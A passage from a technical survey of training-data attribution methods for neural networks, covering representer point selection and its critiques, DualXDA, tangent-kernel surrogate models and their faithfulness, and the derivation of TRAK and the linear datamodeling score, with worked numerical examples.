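Yeh and colleagues checked the reconstruction on VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They refitted the last layer to the network's outputs with $\lambda=0.001$, added up the representer values for each image, and converted the sums to probabilities. These had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual probabilities on both training and test images, and the procedure took less than a minute. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The check also covers only the totals, and many different sets of shares can add up to the same total.

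Their label-repair test is closer to a practical use. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish cars from horses in CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the training labels, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. A simulated user then inspected the training examples in order of $|\alpha_{ij}|$ for the example's given label, corrected the wrong labels, and retrained. Over five random splits, this order uncovered about as many flipped labels as ordering by influence functions and led to higher test accuracy. Both did better than a random order.

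This is weak evidence for representer values, though. When the last layer is refit to the labels, $|\alpha_{ij}|$ is proportional to one minus the probability of the given label, so the user was inspecting the examples with the highest loss first, without using the feature similarities.

On CIFAR-10, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per test image, while computing representer values took 7 seconds for the refit and then 0.1 seconds per image. Influence functions also gave every training example a score of exactly zero for over 30% of the test images. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to measuring influence on the test loss, which is flat where the model is confident. An influence function for the logit would avoid this problem.

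### Rankings that depend on the penalty and the class

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, object that the values explain the refitted model, which depends on an arbitrary penalty. They computed the top three training images for one CIFAR-10 test image with four penalties between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-1}$. None of the top three at the weakest penalty were in the top three at any other penalty. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists representer points among post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training and leave its performance unchanged. Representer point selection does leave the original model unchanged, but the exact shares apply to the refitted copy.

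They also found that four test images from the same predicted class had the same top three training images, in the same order. The formula makes this likely, because a representer value is the inner product of $\alpha_{ij}h(x_i)$ and $h(x)$, and only $h(x)$ depends on the test input. A well-trained network often gives inputs of one class similar features, so the ranking hardly changes within a class. This may partly explain the antelope result, since the same four images would probably rank high for many antelopes, misclassified or not.

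Sui and colleagues propose an alternative without a penalty. Assume the trained last layer $W^\dagger$ is near a stationary point of the ordinary loss. Take one small step uphill to nearby weights $W^*$, and expand the loss gradient around them:

$$W^\dagger\approx W^*-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H^{-1}\nabla L_i(W^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss for the last layer. Multiplying by $h(x)$ and giving each training example an equal part of $W^*h(x)$ expresses the prediction as a sum over training examples. The resulting rankings varied within a class and hardly changed with the step size. In label-repair tests on images, the method found about 3% more of the flipped labels than representer points did after checking 40% of the data. On film reviews, it found about 1% more.

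The rankings are probably better, but the shares are not very informative. Since $W^*$ is close to $W^\dagger$, the term $W^*h(x)$ is nearly the whole prediction, and the method divides it equally among all the training examples. Only the remaining term can affect the ranking, and it is essentially a last-layer influence function for the logit. Sui and colleagues note the resemblance, and in their examples the two methods mostly select the same images. The method should therefore behave like influence functions, and like them it requires inverting a curvature matrix.

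### What the earlier layers learned

A training example may matter mainly because it changed how the earlier layers represent inputs. Last-layer values still can't include that effect, because they treat the features from those layers as frozen.

Yeh, the lead author of the original method, later tested how much is lost by using only the last layer. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues compared representer points with a version of TracIn that uses only the gradients of the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model. TracIn adds up inner products of loss gradients from checkpoints saved during training. For each method, they deleted the 10 to 100 highest-scoring training examples for a test input, retrained the model ten times, and measured the average change in its prediction for the correct class. For a small language model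 that detects toxic comments, deletions chosen by representer values lowered the prediction by 0.008, and those chosen by word-embedding gradients lowered it by 0.100. On news topics, the figures were 0.016 and 0.166.

Representer points may do badly here partly because a share isn't meant to predict the effect of a removal. Influence functions restricted to the last layer are meant to predict it, yet they lowered the prediction by only 0.008 and 0.018, so the choice of layer seems to be a large part of the problem. Yeh, Taly and colleagues attribute this to a "cancellation effect". In a small convolutional news classifier, the gradients of different examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first. Examples that all act on the same few features get large scores of opposite sign, as in the first row of the table above, and these scores distinguish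 poorly between examples.

They limit the finding to classifiers whose layers were all trained together and say it may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned. In that case, the fine-tuning data changed only the last layer, so last-layer values include all of its effect.

### Other penalties and other losses

The theorem depends on the L2 penalty, but similar results exist for others. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, derive one for penalties that favor simple structure, such as the $\ell_1$ penalty $\lambda\sum_k|\theta_k|$, which sets many weights of a linear model to zero. For a nonzero weight, stationarity gives $-\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i'x_{ik}=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_k)$. Multiplying by $|\theta_k|/\lambda$ turns the right side into $\theta_k$, and so

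$$\theta^\top x=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(-\frac{\ell_i'}{n\lambda}\Big)\sum_k|\theta_k|\,x_{ik}\,x_k .$$

The similarity now counts each feature in proportion to its weight and ignores features that the model doesn't use. Tsai and colleagues prove a similar result for low-rank matrices and apply it to recommender systems, whose final layer multiplies a user's features by an item's, a product the original theorem doesn't cover. The analysis still treats the layers below as fixed.

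Changing the loss instead of the penalty can make the scores sparse. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for every example it classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. It minimizes $\frac12\lVert W\rVert^2$ plus $C$ times the total loss, so $C$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. Examples beyond the margin have a loss derivative of zero and drop out of the sum. An example that falls short of the margin has a coefficient of $C$ for its own class, $-C$ for the strongest rival class and zero for the rest. Among those examples, the ranking depends only on feature similarity. On a set of animal photographs with $C=0.1$, 0.1% of the training images accounted for practically all of the attribution.

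Yolcu and colleagues also state a theorem that these shares equal influence functions for every example that isn't exactly on the margin. Their proof sets the curvature matrix to the identity, which is valid only if no other example is on the margin either. Consider a two-class support vector machine with one weight, $C=0.8$, and two positive examples with features 1 and 0.5. The fitted weight is 1, which puts the first example exactly on the margin. For a test input with feature 1, the second example's share is $0.8\cdot0.5=0.4$. Slightly reducing that example's weight in the training loss doesn't change the prediction, because the first example's coefficient grows to compensate, and deleting it lowers the prediction by only 0.2. Support vector machines often have examples on the margin, so the shares are not a reliable guide to the effect of removing an example here either.

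Yolcu and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on three image classifiers and seven kinds of test. By average rank, their own method came fourth, second and first on the three classifiers. Including preparation, it was 175 to 520 times faster than the most efficient version of influence functions. On the animal photographs, it detected misleading shortcuts in the training data perfectly, whereas representer points scored 0.2. Representer points were also poor at finding mislabeled images there, unlike in the original test with a logistic regression. The results still depend on $C$, which controls the strength of the penalty. Low values worked best for finding shortcuts, and high values for selecting a small training set.

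### Splitting a share over input features

A high score doesn't reveal what the two inputs have in common. Yeh and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2018 by differentiating the sum with respect to the test input:

$$\frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x}=\sum_i\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\, h(x_i)^\top h(x)}{\partial x}.$$

This splits an ordinary sensitivity map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the logit, into one map per training example.

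DualXDA does this for both images using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backward through a network layer by layer while keeping the total roughly constant. For each pair, it propagates the training example's share once into the test image and once into the training image. The test-image maps, summed over all training examples, approximately equal the usual relevance map for the prediction.

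In one example, a network correctly classified a wolf, although the relevance map showed its eyes and snout counting against "wolf". The training images with the most negative shares were all foxes, and the map for each wolf-fox pair highlighted the eyes and snout in both images. Some wolves in the training set supported the prediction through the same features, but the foxes outweighed them. Yolcu and colleagues also tested the maps by erasing parts of a handwritten 2. Erasing its upper arc reduced the shares of three training digits with a similar arc by about 67%, and those of two digits without one by about 51%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the test used only one handwritten 2.

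### Scores for last-layer weights only

For logit $j$, the last layer's contribution table has entries $\alpha_{ij}\,h_k(x_i)\,h_k(x)$. Column $k$ sums to $W_{jk}h_k(x)$, the weight times the feature. Because the logit is linear in these weights, this sum is exactly how far the logit falls when the weight is set to zero, and the scores of several weights can be added without error. Switching off the neuron that produces feature $k$ has the same effect on this logit. The table can therefore show which neurons in the last hidden layer connect a training example to a prediction.

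It gives no scores for attention heads, convolutional filters or other components in earlier layers. Relevance propagation passes through those layers only to reach the input, so Eichin and colleagues describe DualXDA as covering data and input features. Yeh and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to a hidden ReLU layer if one treats it as the output of a smaller network and refits it. This splits a hidden neuron's input among the training examples, but it doesn't show how much of the final prediction each example accounts for, because nonlinear layers lie in between.

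A similarity that includes the earlier layers has to use gradients with respect to their weights. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) treats last-layer features as one of several kernel choices, along with the tangent kernel and a kernel derived from influence functions.

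## Replacing the network with a tangent-kernel model

Last-layer scores ignore how a training example changed the earlier layers. One way to include those layers is to compare examples by their gradients with respect to all the weights and fit a new model using these comparisons. This *tangent-kernel surrogate* should make the same predictions as the network. Its predictions are sums over training examples by construction, so the network doesn't have to be at a stationary point. The scores explain the network only to the extent that the surrogate resembles it.

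### Building the surrogate

For squared error, the recipe is short. Choose the weights at which to take gradients, compute $g(x_i)$ for every training example, and fill the matrix $K$ with their inner products. Then solve for the coefficients and predict:

$$\alpha=(K+\gamma I)^{-1}y,\qquad \hat f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

where $\gamma>0$ is the strength of an L2 penalty. Example $i$'s share is $\alpha_i k(x_i,x)$, a representer value again.

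The same matrix inverse also gives the effect of removing an example from the surrogate. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2021) applies a classical leave-one-out formula to the tangent kernel of very wide networks. Write $M$ for $(K+\gamma I)^{-1}$ and $k(x)$ for the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training examples. Deleting example $i$ and refitting changes the prediction by

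$$-\big[k(x)^\top M\big]_i\,\frac{\alpha_i}{M_{ii}}.$$

In the ridge example with the contribution table, the second training example has $\alpha_i=0.6$ and $M_{ii}=0.4$, and its bracketed term is 1. The formula gives a fall of 1.5, which matches refitting exactly, while the example's share was 1.8. Anyone who builds a surrogate by kernel regression can therefore report both the share and the fall with almost no extra computation.

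For a classifier, logistic regression on the kernel values replaces the ridge regression. Each class has one coefficient per training example and a bias, which must be fitted numerically because there is no closed form. Dividing the bias equally among the training examples makes their shares add up to the surrogate's logit.

The linearization also has a constant term, $f(x;\theta_0)$, which the recipe above drops. If we keep it, the kernel only has to fit the residuals $y_i-f(x_i;\theta_0)$. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) describes the end of training similarly, with something close to kernel regression fitting the remaining errors once the kernel has stopped changing. Around trained weights the residuals are usually small, so nearly the whole prediction comes from the constant term, which isn't attributed to any example. It makes sense to drop the constant when dividing up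 a whole prediction, and to keep it when explaining what fine-tuning added to a pretrained model.

### Initial, pretrained or trained weights

The tangent kernel depends on the weights at which it is computed, as a small network shows. Let $f(x)=a(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, and start from $a=1$ and $w=(0,0)$. The tangent kernel there is $x_1x_1'+x_2x_2'$, so both features count equally. Suppose training with weight decay ends at $a=2$ and $w=(2,0)$, so the network uses only the first feature. The kernel is now $8x_1x_1'+4x_2x_2'$, and the first feature counts twice as much as the second. Unlike the initial kernel, the kernel at the trained weights contains some of what the network learned.

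Experiments on real networks support this. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) calls the tangent kernel at the trained weights the "after kernel", and cites earlier work in which this kernel became better than the initial kernel within a few epochs and then improved more slowly. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) trained a network and then fitted a model with the after kernel to the same examples. This model was almost as accurate as the network, but a model fitted with the initial kernel was not. In a physics problem, *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) found that the initial kernel badly underestimated both the uncertainty and the peak of the function to be reconstructed. The after kernel gave reasonable, slightly conservative uncertainties.

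The after kernel poses a problem for attribution because every training example helped shape it, including the one we want to score. Deleting that example from the surrogate changes the coefficients but not the kernel, so the surrogate doesn't show how the network's features would have changed. Last-layer scores have a more severe version of this problem.

Fine-tuning mostly avoids this, because the kernel at the pretrained weights doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data. *More Than a Toy* (2022) found that kernel regression at the pretrained weights came much closer than regression on last-layer features to the accuracy of fine-tuning a whole image network. But the weights still have to stay close to their pretrained values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) encouraged this by penalizing distance from the pretrained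 weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model, by training small low-rank additions to its weight matrices, and measured how far its outputs were from those of its linearization.

On a test of grammatical judgment, the gap fell from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.12 with a penalty of 10, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. On film reviews, a weak penalty of 0.1 widened the gap from 2.79 to 3.40. The gap fell below its starting value only at a penalty of 5, with accuracy almost unchanged. So it seems wiser to measure the gap than to assume that a penalty has closed it.

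### Raw or normalized gradients, and what to do about classes

A raw inner product can be large because the gradients point in similar directions or because they are long. Suppose the test gradient is $(1,1)$ and two training gradients are $(10,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The raw products are 10 and 2, so the first example looks more similar. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives cosines of 0.71 and 1, which reverses the order. Normalization stops a few examples with long gradients from dominating the kernel. But the normalized surrogate is no longer the network's linearization, so the theory of linearized training doesn't apply to it directly.

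A network with $C$ classes has $C$ gradients per example, and the full tangent kernel compares all of them. For 50,000 images and ten classes, that matrix has 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. Most surrogates use a single similarity for all classes, which reduces this to 2.5 billion, and only the coefficients then differ between classes. There are several ways to get one similarity:

- The *trace kernel* adds up the within-class products, $\sum_c g_c(x)^\top g_c(x')$. It needs a backward pass per class for every example.
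- The *pseudo kernel* adds up the logits first and takes the gradient of the sum, which needs one backward pass.
- A third option uses the gradient of the first logit alone.

Because of the softmax, the pseudo kernel can lose the contribution of the earlier layers' gradients. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a cross-entropy loss does not constrain the sum of the logits. If the last layer is at a stationary point with weight decay, each example's coefficients sum to zero across classes, and so the classes' weight vectors also sum to zero. The sum of the logits then does not depend on the earlier layers, and the pseudo kernel only compares last-layer features. Real networks satisfy this only approximately, but it is a reason to prefer the trace kernel when there are few classes.

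### How faithful the surrogates are

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such surrogates reproduce a network's individual predictions. Earlier work had mostly compared accuracy, but two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual inputs. The surrogate they tested was a logistic regression fitted to the training labels using the kernel at the trained weights.

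Engel and colleagues mainly used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the network's and the surrogate's probabilities for the correct class. It is the fraction of pairs of test inputs that the two models order the same way, minus the fraction that they order differently. A $\tau$ of 0.7 means that the models agree on 85% of pairs. They preferred $\tau$ to the Pearson correlation because of a thought experiment about two unrelated models that are both nearly always right. The models' outputs would cluster near 0 and 1, giving a Pearson correlation of almost 1 but a $\tau$ of about 0.5. Zero therefore isn't always the right baseline for $\tau$, and comparing two networks trained from different random seeds would give a better one.

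With the normalized trace kernel, $\tau$ was at least 0.70 in all eight experiments. It was lowest for MobileNetV2, a compact image network, and highest, at 0.88, for small convolutional networks that distinguish two kinds of clothing. Engel and colleagues compared six kernels on ResNet-18, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, and on BERT-base, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Shared errors are inputs that both models put in the same wrong class, reported as a fraction of the inputs that either model got wrong.

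| Kernel | ResNet-18: $\tau$ | ResNet-18: shared errors | BERT-base: $\tau$ | BERT-base: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, normalized | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Trace, raw | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Trace, normalized, projected | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo, normalized, projected | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Activations from many layers | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
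| Last-layer features | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

All twelve surrogates came within 0.6 percentage points of their networks' accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. The normalized trace kernel did best by $\tau$ on both networks, and normalization made a large difference. The other measure, shared errors, gives a different order. On BERT-base, the last-layer kernel had the most shared errors and the trace kernels had the fewest. I would not call the trace kernel the most faithful without qualification, and Engel and colleagues concede that the second measure makes the choice less clear.

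Fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the labels, as in representer point selection, lowered $\tau$ for the normalized trace kernel from 0.78 to 0.44 on ResNet-18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 on BERT-base. This is surprising, because outputs contain more information about the network than labels do. Engel and colleagues speculate that labels work better because the surrogate then solves the same optimization problem as the network. The result might also depend on how they fitted the surrogate, since $\tau$ for the pseudo kernel on ResNet-18 rose from 0.41 to 0.67.

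### What projection changed

Exact kernels for networks of this size require a lot of computation, so Engel and colleagues multiplied each gradient by a random matrix that reduced it from millions of numbers to 10,240. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, and large errors in the kernel entries were exponentially rare.

For ResNet-18, projection cut the time to compute the trace kernel from 389 hours to 1.1 hours on one GPU, and $\tau$ fell from 0.78 to 0.74. For BERT-base, it cut the time from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes, and $\tau$ fell by only 0.01. These speedups are probably exaggerated, because Engel and colleagues computed the exact kernels layer by layer, which they later judged inefficient. They still recommend the projected trace kernel for networks with few outputs, which seems right because it lost so little faithfulness. For networks with many outputs, they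 suggest the projected pseudo kernel, which took 7 minutes on ResNet-18 but had the lowest $\tau$ there.

### Poisoned images and other tests

Engel and colleagues also put a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. A network trained on this data learned to assign the target class to any image with a square. To detect such images at test time, they found the five training images most similar to each test image and flagged the test image if at least three of the five were poisoned. When they measured similarity with the trace kernel, nearly every flagged image had a square, and no image with a square was missed. With last-layer features, fewer than 2% of flagged images had one.

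This is good evidence for including the earlier layers in the similarity, but it doesn't test the surrogate's shares, because the detector never uses the coefficients. The surrogates were also less faithful to this network than to the ordinary networks. For the trace kernel, $\tau$ was 0.64 on clean test images and 0.57 on images with the square.

Two other results limit what a user should conclude from the scores. Engel and colleagues found that, with the normalized kernel, the shares were spread over thousands of images, and no small group dominated any prediction they examined. Showing someone the five highest-scoring images without the whole distribution would therefore be misleading. Surrogates can also fail on unusual inputs. Support vector machines built on the tangent kernel of small digit classifiers were much more vulnerable to adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image chosen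 to cause errors) than the networks themselves.

### Matching predictions does not guarantee matching scores

A high $\tau$, like the earlier check on VGG-16, is evidence only about the totals, which don't determine the shares. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (Shin, Rho and Kang, 2026) proves a version of this for Data Shapley values, which score a training example by how much adding it to random subsets of the other examples improves performance on average. Computing these values normally requires training on a huge number of subsets. An earlier method, FreeShap, computes the tangent kernel once at the pretrained weights and replaces each training run with a kernel regression.

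Shin and colleagues studied how approximating that kernel to save more time affects the scores. If the approximate kernel is close to the exact one, every example's score is close too, but the scores may be wrong if only the predictions on the full data agree. They constructed cases in which a common approximation, built from a random sample of the kernel's columns, very probably leaves the full-data predictions exactly unchanged but gets some scores wrong by a constant fraction.

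In an experiment with BERT on 2,000 film reviews, the sampled kernel predicted about as well as one that kept the largest eigenvalues, but its data scores were less accurate and sometimes got worse as the kernel approximation improved. This experiment compared two kernel models, not a kernel model with a network, but any surrogate can predict well and still give inaccurate data scores. Anyone who wants to use the scores to decide which data to delete can check them by deleting some and retraining the network.

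### Influence functions with one unknown per example

The surrogate also offers another way to compute influence functions. Sun and Valaee start from a network linearized around reference weights $\theta'$ and trained with the penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2$. By stationarity, the fitted weights are $\theta'$ plus a weighted sum of training gradients. Refitting without some of the examples gives weights of the same form, with different coefficients. The difference between the two fits is therefore also a weighted sum of training gradients, and we can write

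$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^*+J^\top\Delta\alpha .$$

Here $J$ has one row for each pair of training example and output. We solve for $\Delta\alpha$, which has one number per row of $J$, instead of for millions of new weights. The output at $x$ changes by $k(x)^\top\Delta\alpha$.

Some of those numbers need no calculation, because deleting an example cancels its old coefficient. For the retained examples, Sun and Valaee expand the loss to second order, as in an ordinary influence function. They then solve a linear system built from $K$ and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the first deletion in the ridge example, $\Delta\alpha=(-0.2,\,0.067)$, which reproduces the unchanged prediction.

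The equivalence with the original problem rests on three assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the model's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.
- The penalty is positive. Together with convexity, this guarantees a unique best set of weights.
- $J$ has full row rank, meaning that no training gradient is a weighted sum of the others. Then each set of weights corresponds to only one $\Delta\alpha$.

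Two identical training examples violate the last assumption, but the new weights and predictions are still unique in that case. Sun and Valaee also require the model to have been trained to convergence.

The linear system has one unknown for each output of each retained example, regardless of the number of parameters, so it shrinks as more examples are deleted. Sun and Valaee compared the two forms on linearized networks trained on 2,000 digits in ten classes and on 2,000 photographs in two classes, deleting between 10% and 90% of the data. The new form was generally faster and came about as close to the retrained weights as the old one. These timings apply when $K$ is already in memory. Computing $K$ requires a gradient for every example and output, so it is worthwhile mainly for someone who will test many deletions.

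### How the penalty affects both forms

For an ordinary network, both forms depend on training staying close to the linearization. Sun and Valaee tested this with a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons. They trained the network and its linearization to tell 3s from 8s on 10,000 digits, for 4,000 epochs and with several penalties, then used both forms to estimate the effect of deleting data.

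With a strong penalty, the network stayed close to its linearization, and both estimates matched the retrained network well. As the penalty weakened, the weights moved further, the linearization became less accurate, and both estimates became unreliable. Switching to the example side reduces computation but doesn't correct the linearization's errors.

The strong penalty also reduced test accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found almost no such loss with moderate penalties, probably because a pretrained model starts near a good solution, whereas Sun and Valaee's network started from random weights. Tangent-kernel scores are therefore easier to justify for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

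### Choosing the smaller matrix

Because of the duality described earlier, influence functions and kernel regressions can be computed on either the example side or the parameter side. The practical rule is to use the example side if the number of examples times the number of outputs is less than the number of parameters, and the parameter side otherwise.

With 5,000 examples, 10 million parameters and one output, the choice is easy:

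| | Example side | Parameter side |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Matrix entries | 25 million | 100 trillion |
| Memory at 4 bytes per entry | 100 MB | 400 TB |

The gradients themselves would take 200 GB, but a program can compute the kernel in blocks without storing them all at once. With ten outputs and a full kernel, the example-side matrix has 50,000 rows and takes 10 GB, which is still manageable. With 1,000 outputs it takes 100 TB. The example side is still the smaller of the two, but neither is practical. Sharing one kernel between classes brings the matrix back to 100 MB.

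Compressing the gradients changes the comparison, because the size of the parameter-side matrix then depends on the number of coordinates kept. After a projection to 10,240 coordinates, this matrix has about 105 million entries. The 5,000-example kernel is still smaller, but a kernel for a million examples would have a trillion entries. Shin and colleagues therefore replace the kernel with a small set of features per example, often 1% as many as there are examples, and solve on the feature side. On data selection, this was up to 22 times faster than FreeShap with about the same accuracy, although for one language model and dataset it was only 1.4 times faster. TRAK, which uses the same kind of gradient kernel on large training sets, also projects the gradients and inverts the small feature-side matrix.

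## TRAK: scoring training examples with projected gradients

TRAK stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". Like the surrogates above, it treats a trained network as a linear model on per-example gradients, but it uses the trained weights as the solution instead of fitting a new model. Each score estimates how the output would change if the network were retrained without one example, rather than that example's share of the prediction.

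### The output function

For a classifier, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class,

$$f(x;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. Solving for $p$ gives $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, so the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$-\log p=\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right).$$

This is the loss of a two-class logistic regression in which every label is 1, however many classes the network has. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct, then $f=\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ and both sides equal about 0.36.

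Each example now needs only one gradient. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the trace kernel would need 1,000 backward passes per image. The pseudo kernel also needs only one backward pass per image, but unlike the log-odds, it depends on the sum of the logits.

Unlike the loss, the log-odds also doesn't flatten out where the network is confident. As $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by only 0.009, while the log-odds rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The log-odds requires a label for the test input, and if there is none, the predicted class is the obvious substitute.

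### Linearizing and projecting

TRAK next replaces $f$ with its linearization around the trained weights $\theta^*$. For training example $i$, this is $g(x_i)^\top\theta+b_i$, where $b_i=f(x_i;\theta^*)-g(x_i)^\top\theta^*$ is a constant. The result is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients. The constants affect the formulas below only through the predicted probabilities, which can be taken directly from the network.

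This regression has one coefficient per network weight, so its curvature matrix is far too large to invert. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $\Omega$ with $k$ columns of normally distributed entries:

$$\phi(x)=\Omega^\top g(x).$$

The projection approximately preserves inner products. Stacking the projected gradients $\phi_i$ of the training examples gives an $n\times k$ matrix $\Phi$. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used $k=20{,}000$, so the $k\times k$ matrix to invert has 400 million entries and takes 1.6 GB.

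The projection matrix can be a bigger problem, since it would take up more than a terabyte for a model with 300 million weights and $k=1{,}024$. Park and colleagues' software avoids storing the matrix by generating its entries on the GPU as needed.

### One Newton step

At a minimum, the loss gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. Without example $i$, they add up to minus that example's own loss gradient, which is $(1-p_i)\phi_i$. One step of Newton's method multiplies this vector by the inverse curvature matrix of the remaining examples and moves the weights in the opposite direction. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, expresses that inverse through the inverse for all the examples, so there is no need to invert a new matrix for each deletion. The predicted fall in the output is

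$$f(x;\theta^*)-f(x;\theta^*_{-i})\;\approx\;\frac{\phi(x)^\top A^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-h_i},$$

with $A=\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$ and $h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top A^{-1}\phi_i$. Here $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, the second derivatives of the loss.

The numerator is an influence function that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix. The denominator corrects for the fact that deleting an example also removes its contribution to that matrix. The number $h_i$ is the example's *leverage*, which lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the model's prediction for the example depends mostly on that example.

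Park and colleagues found that neither $R$ nor the denominator improved their results, so they dropped both. That leaves the formula that TRAK uses for a single network:

$$\tau(x)=\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q .$$

$Q$ is diagonal with entries $1-p_i$, and $\tau(x)$ contains one score for each training example. A positive score predicts that removing the example would lower the output. For other losses, the entry of $Q$ is $-\ell_i'$. Park and colleagues' appendix omits the minus sign, so code that followed it literally would reverse the sign of every score.

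Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, add a ridge term to the inverse, giving $(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Park and colleagues leave it out, since $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is normally invertible when $k$ is well below $n$. The scale of $\Omega$ cancels in the original formula, but with a ridge term, doubling $\Omega$ has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by four, so anyone who adds the term needs to know how the software scales $\Omega$.

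### The ridge example again

The earlier ridge regression has two training examples, $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(1,1)$ with label 2, and predicts 2.0 for the test input $(1,2)$. With only two weights, there is nothing to project. The ridge term is essential here, because without it both leverages equal 1 and the full formula divides by zero. With $\lambda=1$, as in training,

$$\Phi^\top\Phi+I=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad(\Phi^\top\Phi+I)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2\\-0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

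Multiplying the test gradient $(1,2)$ by the inverse gives $(0,1)$, whose inner products with the two training gradients are 0 and 1. For squared error, $R$ is the identity, and the shortfalls 0.2 and 0.6 replace $1-p_i$. The simplified scores are therefore 0 and 0.6. The full formula also divides each score by one minus the example's leverage. The leverages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the divisors are 0.6 and 0.4.

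| | Share of the prediction | Simplified formula | With the leverage denominator | Fall after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (1,0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example (1,1) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The full formula matches refitting exactly because the objective is quadratic, and one Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic. Both formulas give the first example a score of 0, despite its share of 0.2, because the inverse matrix accounts for how the other example would compensate if the first were removed.

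The simplified formula gets the order right but underestimates the second effect by more than half. In the earlier case of two identical examples, the denominator also raises the estimate from 0.03 to the correct 0.06. The denominator usually matters less for large datasets. Leverages add up to at most $k$, so they average at most $k/n$. If they are all similar, the denominator hardly changes the ranking, but someone reporting an effect in log-odds should still include it.

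Neither version is reliable for groups of examples. Deleting both examples lowers the prediction by 2.0, but the two correct single-example effects add up to only 1.5.

### Averaging over models and thresholding

Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can give different outputs for the same input, and no score assigned to the training data can account for that difference. TRAK therefore averages over $M$ networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, typically half.

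Using subsets also helps with duplicates. Deleting one of two identical training examples may have little effect while the other remains, but can have a large effect in a subset that contains only one of them (0.06 and 0.67 in the two-copy example). The average over subsets includes both cases.

Park and colleagues average $Q$ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiply the averages. Each network contributes to the scores of all examples, which worked slightly better than using it only for examples in its training subset. A likely reason is that $1-p_i$ is close to zero for many examples a network was trained on, and is more informative when it comes from networks that weren't trained on the example.

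The last step, soft-thresholding, moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. It assumes that each output depends on relatively few examples. The $M$ networks can also be used to choose the threshold, because each was trained on a known subset of the examples. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two tasks with only two classes, CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question).

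### The linear datamodeling score

To compare methods, Park and colleagues introduced the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). It tests whether data scores predict the outputs of models trained on other subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of its examples' scores:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x)=\text{rank correlation over } j \text{ of }\;\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(x)\;\text{ and }\;f(x;\theta^*(S_j)).$$

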